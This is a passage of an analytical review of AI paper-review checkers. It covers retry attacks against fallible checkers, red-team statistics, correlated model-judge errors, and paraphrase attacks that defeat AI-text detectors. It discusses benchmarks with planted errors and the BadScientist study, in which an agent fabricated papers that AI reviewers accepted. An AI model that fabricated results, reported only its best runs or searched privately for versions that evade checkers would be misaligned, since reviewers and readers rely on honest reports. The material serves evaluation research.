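A pass also loses value if the producer made many attempts and showed only the successful one. If a checker has 90% recall and its verdicts on successive versions of a false paper are independent, each version has a 10% chance of passing, and the chance that *n* versions all fail is 0.9ⁿ. For 22 versions this is just under 10%, so the producer has about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. With 99% recall, the producer would need 230 versions for the same chance. The AAAI-26 system costs under a dollar per review, so 230 reviews would cost less than $230, about a fifth of the $1,120 cost of each paper written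 by the FARS system.

Honest authors benefit from retries too, since the checker wrongly flags a tenth of sound papers. If everyone at the conference could try 22 times in private, nearly all 950 sound papers would pass, and so would about 45 of the 50 false ones. A pass would then lower the chance that a paper is false from 5% to 4.5%, compared with 0.6% if each paper had only one attempt.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines a training method in which a model answers each problem several times and an automatic grader marks the answers. A single grader's errors on answers to the same problem tended to occur together, though some of this may only reflect differences in how hard the problems were. If a checker always misses the same tenth of falsehoods and always catches the rest, rewording a rejected paper 22 times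 would not help its author, who would have to change the false claim itself. In an intermediate case, the checker catches half of all falsehoods 99% of the time and the other half 81% of the time, and about 59% of false papers would pass at least once in 22 tries. An author who learns from each rejection may need far fewer tries.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester draws 300 deceptive papers at random from a large collection and the checker rejects them all. If 1% of the collection could get past the checker, the chance of 300 rejections in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the papers in the collection could get past the checker. Here, 95% confidence means that the method sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because if none of *n* independent attempts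 succeeds, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from AI models. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. Even the 1% limit offers little protection against a persistent producer, since an attack that works 1% of the time has a 90% chance of working at least once in 230 independent tries.

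The limit also covers only attacks like those in the collection. Suppose all 300 papers contained altered statistics and the checker works by recomputing statistics. It would reject every one of them, yet accept a paper built on carefully simulated data. Another 3,000 papers with altered statistics would not reveal this weakness. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution of inputs places no limit on the failure rate under another, unless the tester can justify an assumption that links them. An adaptive producer deliberately violates that assumption by looking for the kind of paper the tester left out.

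Three hundred attacks may also amount to fewer than 300 trials. If the tester wrote ten variants of each of 30 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the count by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The test is then worth about 158 independent attacks, and the limit rises to 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation. She is stricter about adaptive attacks, counting a hundred attempts by an expert who learns from each as one trial.

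A single skilled campaign can still provide more evidence than a long list of routine prompts. Suppose a campaign defeats 90% of weak checkers but only 10% of strong ones. If it fails against a checker, the odds that the checker is weak fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculated that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 items to provide as much evidence, if the worse model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the better model on half as many. But if the campaign also defeats 90% of strong checkers, its failure provides no evidence. A high attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of a test. Testers also need to try the campaign on a checker they already know is weak, and Kaur found that AI laboratories almost never report the result.

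### Adding more checkers

If three checkers each have 70% recall and miss falsehoods independently, all three miss a given falsehood with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. A conference that rejects any paper with at least one flag would therefore catch 97.3% of falsehoods. If each checker also has an independent false-positive rate of 10%, the conference would reject 27% of sound papers, up from 10% with a single checker. Requiring two flags cuts that to 2.8%, but recall drops to 78.4%, not much better than a single checker's 70%.

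If the three checkers always miss the same falsehoods, combined recall stays at 70%. Partial overlap also limits combined recall. Suppose none of the three can detect a fifth of falsehoods, perhaps because the fabricated data are consistent throughout, and each independently catches 87.5% of the rest. Each checker still has 70% recall, but together they catch only 79.8%, and adding more checkers that miss the same fifth could not raise the total above 80%.

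Measurements suggest that language models share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, unanimous panels were right 90.9% of the time on a language-inference task, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that shared errors produce no contradictions when they are internally consistent, so a tester cannot always find them by looking for conflicting verdicts.

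Checkers that work in different ways are more likely to miss different errors. *Theoria* (2026) compares a method that verifies a solution step by step with two model judges that assess it as a whole. At least one of the three erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two. A held-out test on new battery cells differs even more from reading the report, because it uses evidence the report does not contain.

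The producer can undo some of this benefit if it can run all the checkers in private and search for a version that passes them all. With a single checker at 70% recall, seven independent tries give it a better than 90% chance of success. With three independent checkers, it needs 85 tries for the same chance.

### When false and sound papers look alike

A theorem about AI-generated text sets a limit on any checker that sees only a document. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector of such text satisfies

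AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two sources of text differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two sources give to each possible text. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots a detector's recall against its false-positive rate as its threshold varies. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random AI text a more machine-like score than a random human text (counting ties as half), so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the TV between AI and human text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

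The limit holds because TV is also the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in the set. The texts that a detector flags form such a set, so its recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags at most 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Averaging this limit on recall over all false-positive rates gives the formula.

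Sadasivan and colleagues argued that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text will shrink as models get better at imitating people. There are too many possible texts to measure TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. By this measure, larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, came closer to human text. They also attacked detectors by having a model paraphrase AI-generated text repeatedly. This cut the recall of one detector, which detects a statistical pattern hidden in the model's word choices, from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false-positive rate.

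Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Suppose 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts share some habit of style, and the two sources are otherwise identical, so TV is 0.2. A detector using that habit would be right about a single text 60% of the time. Given 101 independent texts from one account, it could check whether most of them show the habit and be right about 98% of the time. The theorem still holds, but TV is now measured between whole collections of texts, and it approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance between single texts, so halving that distance quadruples the number needed.

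In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Passages that depend on one another, such as sentences on the same topic, add less. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) similarly reports that text a model had paraphrased to evade detection became distinguishable from human writing once enough documents were available. Both results concern the same mathematics, and they conflict only if someone applies the reply to a single document.

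None of this shows whether a text is true. The battery report would be just as false if an engineer had written it. If 5% of human-written papers and 5% of AI-written papers were false, even a perfect detector of AI text would not change the 5% chance that any given paper was false.

The theorem still matters for falsehoods because, as Sadasivan and colleagues note, it holds for any two distributions, so false papers can replace AI text and sound papers can replace human text. The conference checker's 80% recall at a 10% false-positive rate is possible only if the total variation distance between the two groups is at least 0.7. A producer who imitates the style, structure and typical results of sound papers reduces that distance. If it falls to 0.1, no checker that reads only the papers can exceed 20% recall at the same false-positive rate.

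Collecting more papers by the same author doesn't solve this problem, because an author's papers are not all true or all false, whereas all the posts from an automated account have the same origin. A poor record can justify closer scrutiny, but it doesn't show which claim is wrong. More measurements of the same claim do help, because the claim is either true or false in all of them. Testing the battery model on several new batches of cells is therefore like reading more posts from one account. Access to code and logs can also help, since TV never falls when a checker sees more.

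### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives a general account of why failed attempts to refute a claim can support it. She builds on Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim earns its standing by surviving such attempts, and she sets two requirements. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have passed a test that it would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. The probability in the second requirement is the severity of the test.

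The battery agent's own test meets only the first requirement. The 2.1% error agreed with the claim, but a model that had only learned to recognise individual cells would have done equally well. A test on cells from a new batch would probably have exposed such a model, so passing it would have supported the claim. Mayo adds that sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough. A critic model told to be harsh does not provide a severe test if the flaw is in a file it cannot open.

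Severity also depends on exactly what someone concludes from a test. Mayo gives the example of 100 water temperature readings with an average of 152°F and a standard error of 1°F.

| Claim about the true mean | Chance of an average of 152°F or lower if the mean is only at the claimed threshold |
|---|---|
| Above 150°F | 98% |
| Above 151°F | 84% |
| Above 153°F | 16% |

The same readings therefore support the first claim well but barely support the last one. An AI agent can make the same mistake by reporting a real improvement and then claiming a larger one than its data support.

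On Mayo's account, hidden retries are a problem because they make a test less severe. If a false paper has a 90% chance of passing within 22 attempts, the attempts together are a test of very low severity, even though the checker catches 90% of falsehoods each time. The same applies to an agent that runs one method 20 times and reports the best score. Mayo calls such choices biasing selection effects.

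Many Bayesians disagree with her about how far these choices matter. Under the likelihood principle, the evidence that data provide about competing hypotheses depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes those data, so it makes no difference whether the researcher chose the hypothesis after seeing the data or planned to stop collecting data as soon as the result looked good. Mayo thinks it matters because both practices can make it easier for a false claim to pass. The dispute has little effect on the conference example as long as the reader knows about the retries. The evidence is then "passed at least once in 22 attempts", and Bayes' rule correctly gives it little weight. The practical danger is that the producer reports only the pass.

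### Objections to severity

Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein objected that a claim can pass a severe test and still probably be false. In the standard example, a medical test has false-positive and false-negative rates of 5%, and one person in 1,000 has the disease. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has only a 1.9% chance of having the disease, even though a healthy person would very probably have tested negative. The same problem arises with the conference checker if 950 of the 1,000 papers are false. Then 190 false papers and 45 sound ones pass, so 81% of the papers that pass are false.

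Dethier's *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* assesses Mayo's replies. Mayo says her method was never meant for a case picked at random from a population with a known base rate, where everyone agrees that Bayes' rule applies. Dethier finds this plainly correct. Mayo also argues that scientists really want to know how well somebody has probed a hypothesis rather than how probable it is. Dethier thinks Mayo's critics have not shown that probability matters more, and uses a lottery example to support this. Someone who holds one of 10,000 tickets can be 99.99% sure of having lost, but would be just as sure if the ticket had won, so many philosophers deny that the holder knows the ticket lost.

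In Mayo's remaining reply, which reverses the example, a student passes a college-readiness test with 5% error rates but comes from a town where only one resident in 1,000 is ready for college. If the town's rate sets the starting probability, the student's result hardly matters, which seems unfair and possibly wrong. Dethier doubts that this will persuade a committed Bayesian. The same concern applies to an editor who judges a paper mainly by the record of its author's institution. But a conference needs the base rate to work out how many false papers it has accepted.

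Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, object that Mayo's definition of severity neglects how specific a prediction is. A correct forecast of rain on the third, fourth and seventh of next month is more impressive than a correct forecast of three rainy days, because 4,060 different patterns of rain would satisfy the vaguer forecast. They also argue that severity makes sense only in comparison with a rival claim. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", but it is weak evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "fewer than 80% are".

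Mayo replies that the swan example shows the danger of choosing a convenient alternative. The claim that 90% are white needs a test against every other percentage, and beating one implausible alternative doesn't rule out the rest. She holds that the chance of a false claim failing the test already accounts for specificity. Her reply applies to AI-generated results, which often consist of a comparison with an existing method. The battery model's 2.1% was far better than the company's 6%, but the claim could be false even if the model was better than the old method.

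A review of Mayo's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that severely testing each part of a claim may still leave the whole claim in doubt. A conjunction can never be more probable than its least probable part, and ten independent parts that are each 95% likely to be true have only a 60% chance of all being true. Mayo answers that independent lines of evidence can converge and make a conclusion more secure than any of them could alone, but the reviewer complains that she does not say when this gain outweighs the accumulated risk. Results on debate suggest part of an answer, which is that convergence helps when an argument can survive several mistakes but not when every step must hold.

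In the water example, a statistical model gives the probability that a false claim would have failed the test. No such model exists for an AI reviewer reading a paper, so someone has to estimate that probability by testing the reviewer on planted errors or deceptive papers. The estimate holds for a new paper only if that paper's flaws resemble the ones in the test.

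## Experiments with errors planted in research papers

Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI-26 reviewer on published papers in which they had planted errors. Since late 2025, several other groups have planted hundreds of errors, mostly using language models to write them. A planted error may change a number, break a step in a proof or delete part of the method.

### From a real paper to a test item

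Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, sampled 74 papers from eight arXiv subject classes, ranging from econometrics to genomics. A program picked out equations, proofs, claims and experimental passages where an error could be planted. A language model rewrote some of them and explained why each new version was wrong. A second model discarded edits that looked like typing errors or were harmless, such as a changed parameter that still met its stated bounds. The researchers inserted the remaining errors and gave the altered papers to each checker. A checker got credit only if it quoted the altered passage and a grading model agreed that its comment described the planted error.

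A checker could score well on such a test without detecting the errors. If it quoted the entire paper, it would include every altered passage, so *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) limited each checker to ten excerpts of restricted length. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker with web access could also look up the original paper and compare the two versions.

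Xi and colleagues also removed errors that were too easy to find. They had a model list the main claims of 623 machine-learning papers and write an error to undermine each claim. They discarded an error if a fresh copy of the model rated it too obvious, or if another copy, told that the paper contained an error, found it. Of the 9,154 errors written by OpenAI's GPT-5, 468 (5%) passed both tests and a few technical checks. The final benchmark has 713 damaged papers with one error each, written by GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best checker, also GPT-5, found 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages and 9.0% when it could name only one.

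Such a score depends on both the filter and the checker. If a model writes 100 errors, 60 of them easy, a checker that catches 57 of the easy errors and 16 of the other 40 has 73% recall. If the tester removes the easy errors, the same checker's recall drops to 40%. The filter is also partly random. GPT-5 later found 30.9% of the errors that it had written and then missed during filtering, although the final scoring was somewhat more lenient.

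Some planted errors are not errors. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs by hand and judged 33 valid, two invalid and five ambiguous. Xi and colleagues checked 118 by hand and accepted 97% of those generated by GPT-5 and 90% of those generated by Gemini. Most of the errors they rejected restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper.

### Errors that leave nothing to quote

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 types of error. The errors in the first set were so basic that general-purpose models quickly found them all, and Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting text instead of altering it. On the final set, GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors, more than any other system, while Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

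The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. One paper, for example, was missing its statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data) and its assurance that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. Litvak expects that a careful reviewer would ask about the missing statements.

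A checker can usually find an altered number by comparing passages, because it conflicts with a table or sentence elsewhere in the paper. A deleted sentence creates no such conflict, so the checker has to know what a paper of that kind should contain. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models did badly at identifying what had been removed from a document, even when they were also given the original. Seven cases in one field is a small sample, but the difficulty with detecting omissions matters because selective reporting is itself an omission.

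Telling a checker to ask about everything that might be missing would risk producing demands for details that a paper could reasonably leave out. Nguyen and colleagues found such demands in about 15% of the 283 comments that users had voted down on the public reviewing website they run.

The experiments gave conflicting results on other kinds of error. The best configuration that Nguyen and colleagues tested was OpenAIReview, an open-source system from a University of Chicago laboratory, running on GPT-5.5. It caught 71.6% of planted errors in a subset of 24 papers, close to Litvak's figure for psychology. It found 85.2% of faults in experimental design and analysis and 83.3% of false claims, but only 47.3% of small mathematical edits such as a flipped sign. By contrast, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's own GPT-5 checker, tested on 90 planted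 errors, was best at mathematical errors, with 66.7% recall, and caught 55.9% of errors in the text. The two groups made and classified their errors differently, and some of the numerical edits that Nguyen and colleagues planted turned out not to be real errors, so it is too early to say which kinds of mistake are easiest for AI checkers to find.

How the tester words the request also affects the result. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and made sure that a reader could detect each one. In one example, "a 2.25× speed-up" became 2.5× while the results section still gave 2.25×. Two openly available models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to check numbers and figures against each other. Supplying the figures made detection worse, and half of the reviews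 written without them described figures that the model had never received. These models are much weaker than GPT-5.5, so the low totals are weak evidence about the best current systems. But an easily added instruction nearly doubled recall, which suggests that a model writing a general review does not check everything it could.

### Measured gains from pooling

Litvak's systems together caught 93 errors, 22 more than the best one caught alone. Pooling also helped in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, though less. The last column of the table gives the recall each pool would have reached if its members had missed errors independently, calculated from their individual scores.

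| Pool | Best single member | Actual pool | Independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak: 11 systems | 71% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: six models in OpenAIReview | 71.6% | 83.3% | 99.3% |

In each pool, all the checkers missed some of the same errors, so their results were far from independent, and adding similar checkers improves detection only up to a limit. The limited gain came from using different models. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found that the repeats added nothing. Refine.ink, a commercial service, added the most beyond the best model, but it costs about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

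Pooling also multiplies the comments someone has to read. The 11 systems in Litvak's comparison made 3,641 comments on ten papers, counting duplicates. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) illustrate the burden in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. If each run of a checker raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of including a critical error, a person must sift through about 100 issues for each critical error found. They designed their tool, PAT, to avoid this by assigning different parts of a paper to different agents. A final agent merges duplicate comments and uses web search to catch invented references.

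### When a flaw looks like rigour

A checker may miss a planted error because it overlooks the passage, or because it examines the passage and sees nothing wrong. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, separated these causes by making the error easy to locate. They extracted experiments from papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had selected for special presentation, and rewrote each as a proposal of about 1,050 words. A model then planned a flaw and edited it into a copy of the proposal. The median edit changed 2% of the text, or about 20 words. Further checks required that the edit change the experiment, that a reader could recognise the flaw without seeing the original paper, and that the wording not give it away. The model under test had to choose the sounder design in each of the 1,858 resulting pairs.

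Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the designs reversed the second time, and got credit only if it chose the original both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Anthropic's Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs. It scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered in both orders, or 73.5% if refusals count as mistakes.

Models score higher when each order is counted separately than when they must be right in both, and for some the difference is large. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% on the first measure and 43% on the second. On 871 pairs, nearly half of the total, it chose the design in the same position both times. When models were right in only one order, it was usually the one with the original first. Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts how the model judges the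 sound one. In one pair, the tampered design excluded failures from a win rate. A model that read the original first wrote that this "raises a red flag". When it read the tampered design first, it praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect under study.

Ebadian and colleagues took 8,781 cases in which a model was right in only one order, and had another model compare the reasoning behind the right answer with a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of them, the reasoning identified the flaw and explained why it mattered. The models often detected the flaw but gave it too little weight, rather than simply guessing.

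In another pair, the tampered design used captions that caused a supervision leak, meaning that they gave away information the method was supposed to do without. The model identified the leak but called it minor, and it preferred the tampered design because the leak was "explicitly disclosed", whereas the original design left the procedure unspecified. This confuses how well an experiment is described with whether it can support its conclusion. Suppose an experiment tests whether a program can learn to sort photographs of animals without labels, but the captions contain the words "cat" and "dog". Success would not show that the program had learned without labels, however openly the researchers described the captions. The leak is therefore a reason to reject the tampered design, whereas the gap in the original calls for more detail.

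The way Ebadian and colleagues built the pairs may encourage this mistake. When a paper did not state a detail, they recorded it as unspecified, so an edit that fills in the detail can make the flawed design look more complete. But real authors can also make a weak method look careful by describing it at length. Models also favoured flawed designs that followed common practice in the field or came with a plausible justification.

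Several models did better when they were told that one of the designs contained a deliberate flaw, and better still when they were told its category. A reviewer of a real paper has neither hint, and no sound version to compare it with. When models rated each design alone on a scale from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Every model did worse this way than when comparing the two designs directly, by 4 to 19 percentage points.

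Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable. People with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs and judged the planted flaw real and serious in 166 of them. After adjusting for the sample's larger share of difficult cases, Ebadian and colleagues estimated that 86% of the whole benchmark is valid. Only 66% of the pairs that three leading models all failed were valid. On roughly 100 pairs, or 5% of the benchmark, all three models therefore disagreed with an answer that an expert might also dispute. The researchers had also removed pairs that an initial panel of models found easy, so the 78% score would be higher on the full set.

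### Planted and natural errors

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark that tests checkers on 91 real errors from 83 papers. Each paper's authors had acknowledged the errors and corrected or retracted the work. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors.

Teo and colleagues compared the two kinds of error more directly by testing the same reviewing systems on both. They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers and measured how far each was from one of the paper's main claims. Their own system wrote four reviews of each paper, and when an error affected a main claim, at least one of the four reviews mentioned it in over 70% of cases. They then tested the systems on withdrawn papers whose authors had explained the reason for withdrawal. Their system raised a problem similar to the stated reason in only 26.1% of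 these papers, and the other three systems also did worse on them than on the planted errors.

This drop exaggerates the difference between planted and natural errors. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, whereas the systems were designed for machine learning. Authors' explanations were also sometimes vague. One said only that Lemma 9 was flawed, and a review that had questioned the lemma's proof counted as a miss under the stricter scoring rule. Still, planted errors can be recognizable as planted. Human raters looked at 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

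Newer systems do much better on some natural errors. Jayaram and colleagues selected 29 faulty equations and proofs from SPOT, all in mathematics and computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, and PAT, which runs on the same model, found 89.7%. In one paper, the single call accepted a false statement about Banach spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

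Not all of the rise from 21.1% is progress. Jayaram and colleagues used a grader that accepted any logically equivalent description of the error, and they chose a kind of error that models were already relatively good at finding. In four attempts, o3 had found 62.6% of SPOT's faulty equations and proofs but none of its duplicated figures. Newer models may also have read about these retractions during training. Teo and colleagues switched off web search in their test for a similar reason.

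SPOT does not show what natural errors are like either, because it contains only mistakes that somebody had already located precisely and the authors had admitted. Duplicated figures were so common among the candidates that Son and colleagues removed many of them to keep the collection varied. Only two of the 91 errors concern the experimental set-up, perhaps because such faults are rare, or perhaps because they are hard to prove and authors seldom admit them. Litvak considers estimating the true mix from detection rates. If checkers catch a tenth of some kind of error, for example, there are probably ten times as many as they report. Litvak notes that this fails for errors that no checker ever catches.

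### False alarms in papers that were never clean

False alarms are much harder to measure than recall, because nobody has certified that a paper is correct apart from its planted errors. Litvak did not measure them, and neither did Nguyen and colleagues in their planted-error test.

Bianchi and colleagues checked their system's flags on different papers from those in which they planted errors. They ran the system on 2,500 published AI papers, asking it to look only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or contradictory numbers. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers examined 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Most of the mistakes were small, but one invalidated three of the four main theoretical results in its paper. False alarms often came from unusual notation or from errors in converting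 the PDF to text, such as a lost square-root sign.

The same system had 60.0% recall on the planted errors. The precision was measured on mistakes that authors made naturally, and the recall on mistakes that the researchers inserted into five of their own papers, so the two figures together don't fully describe the checker. The 60 papers were also not a typical sample, because the system had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in each. The 53 false alarms amount to almost one per paper. A reviewer could deal with that quickly, but it would matter if a conference rejected papers automatically.

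SPOT counts every flag that does not match a listed error as wrong, so a good checker will score badly if published papers each contain several real errors that nobody has recorded. If a paper has one listed error and four unlisted ones, a perfect checker would report all five and receive a precision of 20%. The model o3 had a precision of only 6.1% on SPOT. Son and colleagues thought unlisted errors were very unlikely, partly because the experts they consulted found that models had misunderstood the papers much as a student might. Most of o3's flags may well have been wrong, but we cannot tell how many from its precision alone.

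*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests for false alarms by including undamaged papers alongside damaged ones. This is the right comparison in principle, but each of its collections has only 15 papers, all from one field and one day. It also relies on a language model to classify many of the alarms as true or false, and that model may make the same mistakes as the checker.

Feedback from users of a deployed tool can provide some evidence that benchmarks lack. On the website run by Nguyen and colleagues, false alarms were the most common reason for downvoting a comment (109 of 283 cases). But users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, far too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

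### No opponent who adapts

In most of these experiments, a language model wrote the errors, and a second model often checked that they were suitable. Nguyen and colleagues warn that models may write the kinds of errors that models detect, so recall could be lower on errors that matter more to human experts. Results also depend on which model writes the errors. All five checkers that Xi and colleagues tested found fewer of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini's, though this may be because Gemini was worse at filtering out its easy errors.

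None of the writers was trying to get a particular paper past a particular reviewer. The filtering in FLAWS suggests what someone who tried could achieve. In the last search for easy errors, GPT-5 found 726 of the remaining 1,358, and the researchers kept the 632 it missed. A dishonest author could run the same search in private, and published results make this easier by showing which errors each tool tends to miss. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* lists such gaming among the risks of using these tools widely.

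Alharbi also kept the contradicting evidence in the papers so that each error could be detected. An author who wanted the 2.5× speed-up to pass would also change the results section.

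## Experiments with papers built to deceive reviewers

A paper built around invented results may contain no contradiction for a reviewer to find. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent write roughly 600 such papers and gave them to AI reviewers. Other groups have altered real papers, either by rewording them to raise their scores or by hiding instructions in them that only a machine can read.

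### Papers with invented results

The agent in *BadScientist* used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write complete papers without running any experiments. Given a topic, such as running small language models on less than a watt of power, it made up results, drew figures from them and wrote the paper. An automatic check confirmed only that the paper compiled and had the expected sections, figures and references.

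For each of 25 topics, the agent wrote four papers under each of six set-ups. In five set-ups it used one presentation trick: claiming unusually large gains, choosing flattering comparisons, adding an elaborate display of statistics, polishing the text and layout, or including a proof with a subtle gap. In the sixth it used all five. Polishing is good practice in an honest paper, but here it made invented results more convincing.

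Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) each read a paper once and gave it an overall score, and the researchers averaged the three scores. To decide what average should count as acceptance, they ran the panel on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, which accepted 31.7% of submissions. A threshold of 7 brought the panel's acceptance rate closest to the conference's. They also used a threshold of 6.667. Real papers that scored at least that high had an estimated chance of 50% or more of having been accepted by the conference.

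| Trick | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Flattering comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Display of statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The models give whole-number scores, so three reviewers' scores must total at least 21 to reach the first threshold and 20 to reach the second. Lowering the required total by that one point raises the share of papers with exaggerated gains that pass from 67% to 82%.

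Even at the stricter threshold, the panel would accept most kinds of fabricated paper more often than real submissions, which it would accept about 32% of the time. It accepted papers with exaggerated gains twice as often as real submissions. Papers that used every trick at once were accepted less often than those that only exaggerated, and they drew the most suspicion. However, every paper used at least one trick, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a trick from the appeal of GPT-5's writing. The polished papers are the closest to a version without tricks, and the panel accepted 44% of them.

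The 82% figure is in some doubt. Jiang and colleagues published the work in 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing, with an abstract that gives acceptance rates of "up to 18%". In the preprint, the lowest rate for any trick is 32%. The new number may be a mistake, since 18% is the share of exaggerated-gains papers that the panel rejected at the lower threshold. It could also come from a revised experiment, but the abstract does not explain the change.

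The *BadScientist* project page lists a best-paper award from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that experimented with AI authors and reviewers. An AI agent also audited the submitted code and noted in Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) that the submission lacked the experimental results, which the researchers had stored elsewhere. The agent wrongly reported that GPT-5 and the three reviewer models did not exist in OpenAI's public service.

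### Raising a concern without rejecting the paper

GPT-5 checked whether each review included a concern about the paper's integrity. Such concerns appeared in 26% to 51% of o3's reviews, depending on the trick, and in fewer than 9% of the reviews by the other two models.

These concerns often had little effect on the score. When o3 raised one, it still gave the paper an accepting score between 26% and 52% of the time. In three of the six set-ups, o4-mini gave an accepting score to every paper it had raised a concern about, though one of those three had only about two such papers. Ebadian and colleagues similarly found that models identified a planted flaw in an experiment and still preferred the flawed version.

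A reviewer can reasonably express doubts about a paper and still recommend accepting it, especially if the reviewer has similar doubts about many sound papers. Whether these models should have rejected the deceptive papers therefore depends on how often they raise the same concerns about real ones. Jiang and colleagues' attempt at a remedy gives some idea of how often they do.

### Asking reviewers to look for fabrication

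The researchers mixed 50 of their fabricated papers with 50 real ICLR 2025 submissions. They then told the reviewers to include a check for fabrication in each review, with a verdict and quoted evidence. The share of papers that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but acceptance also rose, from 28% to 44% at the threshold of 7 and from 37% to 58% at the lower threshold.

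These rates cover all 100 papers (37% of 50 would be 18.5 papers), so some or all of the extra acceptances may have been real submissions. The rates therefore don't show that the check helped fabricated papers get in. The rise in warnings is also weak evidence that the check improved detection, because if 86 of the 100 papers drew a warning, at least 36 of the 50 real ones did.

Jiang and colleagues also asked the models to skip the review and only look for fabrication. The table gives results for each model's verdict on whether a paper was at risk of fabrication.

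| Model | Task | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Review and check | 81.6% | 44.9% |
| o3 | Check only | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| o4-mini | Review and check | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | Check only | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Review and check | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Check only | 24.0% | 12.0% |

Only o3 did much better than guessing at detecting fabricated papers, and only when it also wrote a review. Even then, if 5% of a conference's submissions were fabricated, only about 9% of the papers it flagged would be fabricated, and rejecting every flagged paper would turn away 45% of the real ones. When o4-mini did the check without writing a review, it flagged more real papers than fabricated ones, although with 50 of each the difference could be due to chance.

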